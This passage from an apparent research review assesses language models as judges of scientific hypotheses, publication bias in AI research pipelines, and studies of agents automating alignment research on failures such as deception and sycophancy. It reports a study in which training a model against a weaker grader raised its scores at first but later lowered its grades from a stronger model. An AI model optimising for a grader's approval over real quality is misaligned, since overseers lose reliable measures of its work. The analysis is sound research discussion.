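Language models can also judge which ideas an automated pipeline should pursue. Bao and colleagues compared models in this role with scientists. Their study covered 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Each paper's authors received five of the hypotheses that models had proposed for it and rated each one for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, for a total of 25,139 sets of ratings.

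Three models from 2025 rated the hypotheses on the same scale, from 1 to 9. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' was no higher than 0.35 on any measure. Scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. Models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

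Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the study measures disagreement with experts and can't establish which ratings were right. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI. Training on the scientists' ratings may fix some of the problem. In 69% of biology comparisons, a small model trained this way picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated as more novel, while the standard judges did about as well as chance.

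High ratings are harmless if they rank the ideas correctly, because a laboratory can test the highest-rated ones, but a judge does harm when it approves good and bad ideas at nearly the same rate. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ideas, of which 100 would work, and the laboratory has the capacity to test 100 ideas picked at random from those the judge approves.

| Judge | Good ideas approved | Bad ideas approved | Expected successes in 100 experiments |
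|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 100 | 900 | 10 |
| Generous | 98 | 855 | 10 |
| Selective | 80 | 180 | 31 |

The generous judge is useless to the laboratory, but like the lenient model in the earlier example, it would outscore the stricter judge on a benchmark where 90% of the results are positive. A laboratory that chose its judge by this score would get a third as many successes as it would with the stricter judge.

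Training a model to score well with one judge can eventually lower its scores from a stronger one. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, with Haiku 4.5 also grading the plans. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for a human expert. Its grades rose at first, then fell as training on Haiku's grades continued. Periodically retraining the judge on Opus 4.5's feedback prevented most of this decline. Nobody ran the experiments, so the plans' quality was measured only by a model's grades.

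### The null result gap

Chauhan argues that AI research pipelines amplify the optimism of the literature, and defines the null result gap as

Δ = P(presented as successful | published) − P(true | published).

For psychology, Chauhan puts the share of published hypotheses presented as successful at 92% and the share that are true at 36%, a gap of 0.56. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan then supposes that a pipeline exaggerates positive evidence by a factor of 1.4 when it retrieves papers, 1.3 when it writes about them and 1.2 when it evaluates the result. The combined factor is 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18.

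Chauhan assumed the values of the three factors. The 1.4, for example, is loosely based on the 40-point difference in publication rates that Franco and colleagues found, which doesn't measure what a search program retrieves. Chauhan still finds amplification with lower values, but the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, which rules out a pipeline that corrects the literature. Multiplying psychology's gap by 2.18 gives 1.22. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so Chauhan calls the product an index.

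The estimates of truth are also doubtful because they count a claim as false if a replication failed. In SCORE, the replication rate varied so much with the definition of success that the gap could be from about 15 to 61 points.

Despite its name, the gap doesn't measure how many null results are missing. In the earlier example, 1,000 experiments produced 240 positive papers and 70 null ones. If every paper is correct, the share presented as successful equals the share that truly were, so the gap is zero. Yet 630 null results are unpublished, and a model trained on the papers could still wrongly learn that most experiments work.

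Chauhan describes the figures as first-order estimates and calls for direct measurement. The basic concern is reasonable, since a pipeline can't retrieve a failure that nobody recorded.

Whether models inherit this optimism is uncertain. Lee has proposed testing it on completed clinical trials but has not run the experiment. Lee also proposes showing models related trials that succeeded, related trials that failed, or both, and expects their forecasts to be worse if they see only successes. Lee cites work by Toniato and colleagues in which training on failed chemical reactions improved predictions. That suggests failures contain useful information, but not that models trained without them are too optimistic. The bias may also depend on the question, since one of the models in AlignmentForecastBench tended to predict that bad behaviour would not emerge.

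### The evidence behind claims about automated alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, concluded that automating alignment research on well-characterised failures "may be practical in the near term". Its evidence is measured outcomes. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes and saw the model's scores on several safety benchmarks. The agents tested roughly 150 methods for most failures. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

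The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the agents could learn from each result, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If chance gave each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

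Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier project in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the teacher and the strong model at its best, compared with 23% for two human researchers. This success didn't require accurate forecasts, because agents can test hundreds of ideas and keep the best when a trial takes half an hour. The paper suggests that the sheer number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. But the best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system. Anthropic had also deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

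Without such a measure, researchers often rely on expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between the two AI safety research proposals in each pair. It kept 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

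Even a model that matched the researchers might not choose better projects, because the researchers formed their preferences by reading proposals, not by carrying them out. When Si and colleagues had research ideas carried out, reviewers' expectations barely correlated with how effective the ideas turned out to be.

Accurate forecasts would be more valuable for slow experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make hundreds of trials impractical. They propose training forecasters to pick the most promising fixes, building on work by Wen, Si and colleagues that used pairs of published ideas. Records from their own study could provide better questions. The agents proposed 1,601 methods and described each one before seeing any results, so a forecaster could predict the scores from those descriptions, including the scores of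 methods that failed.
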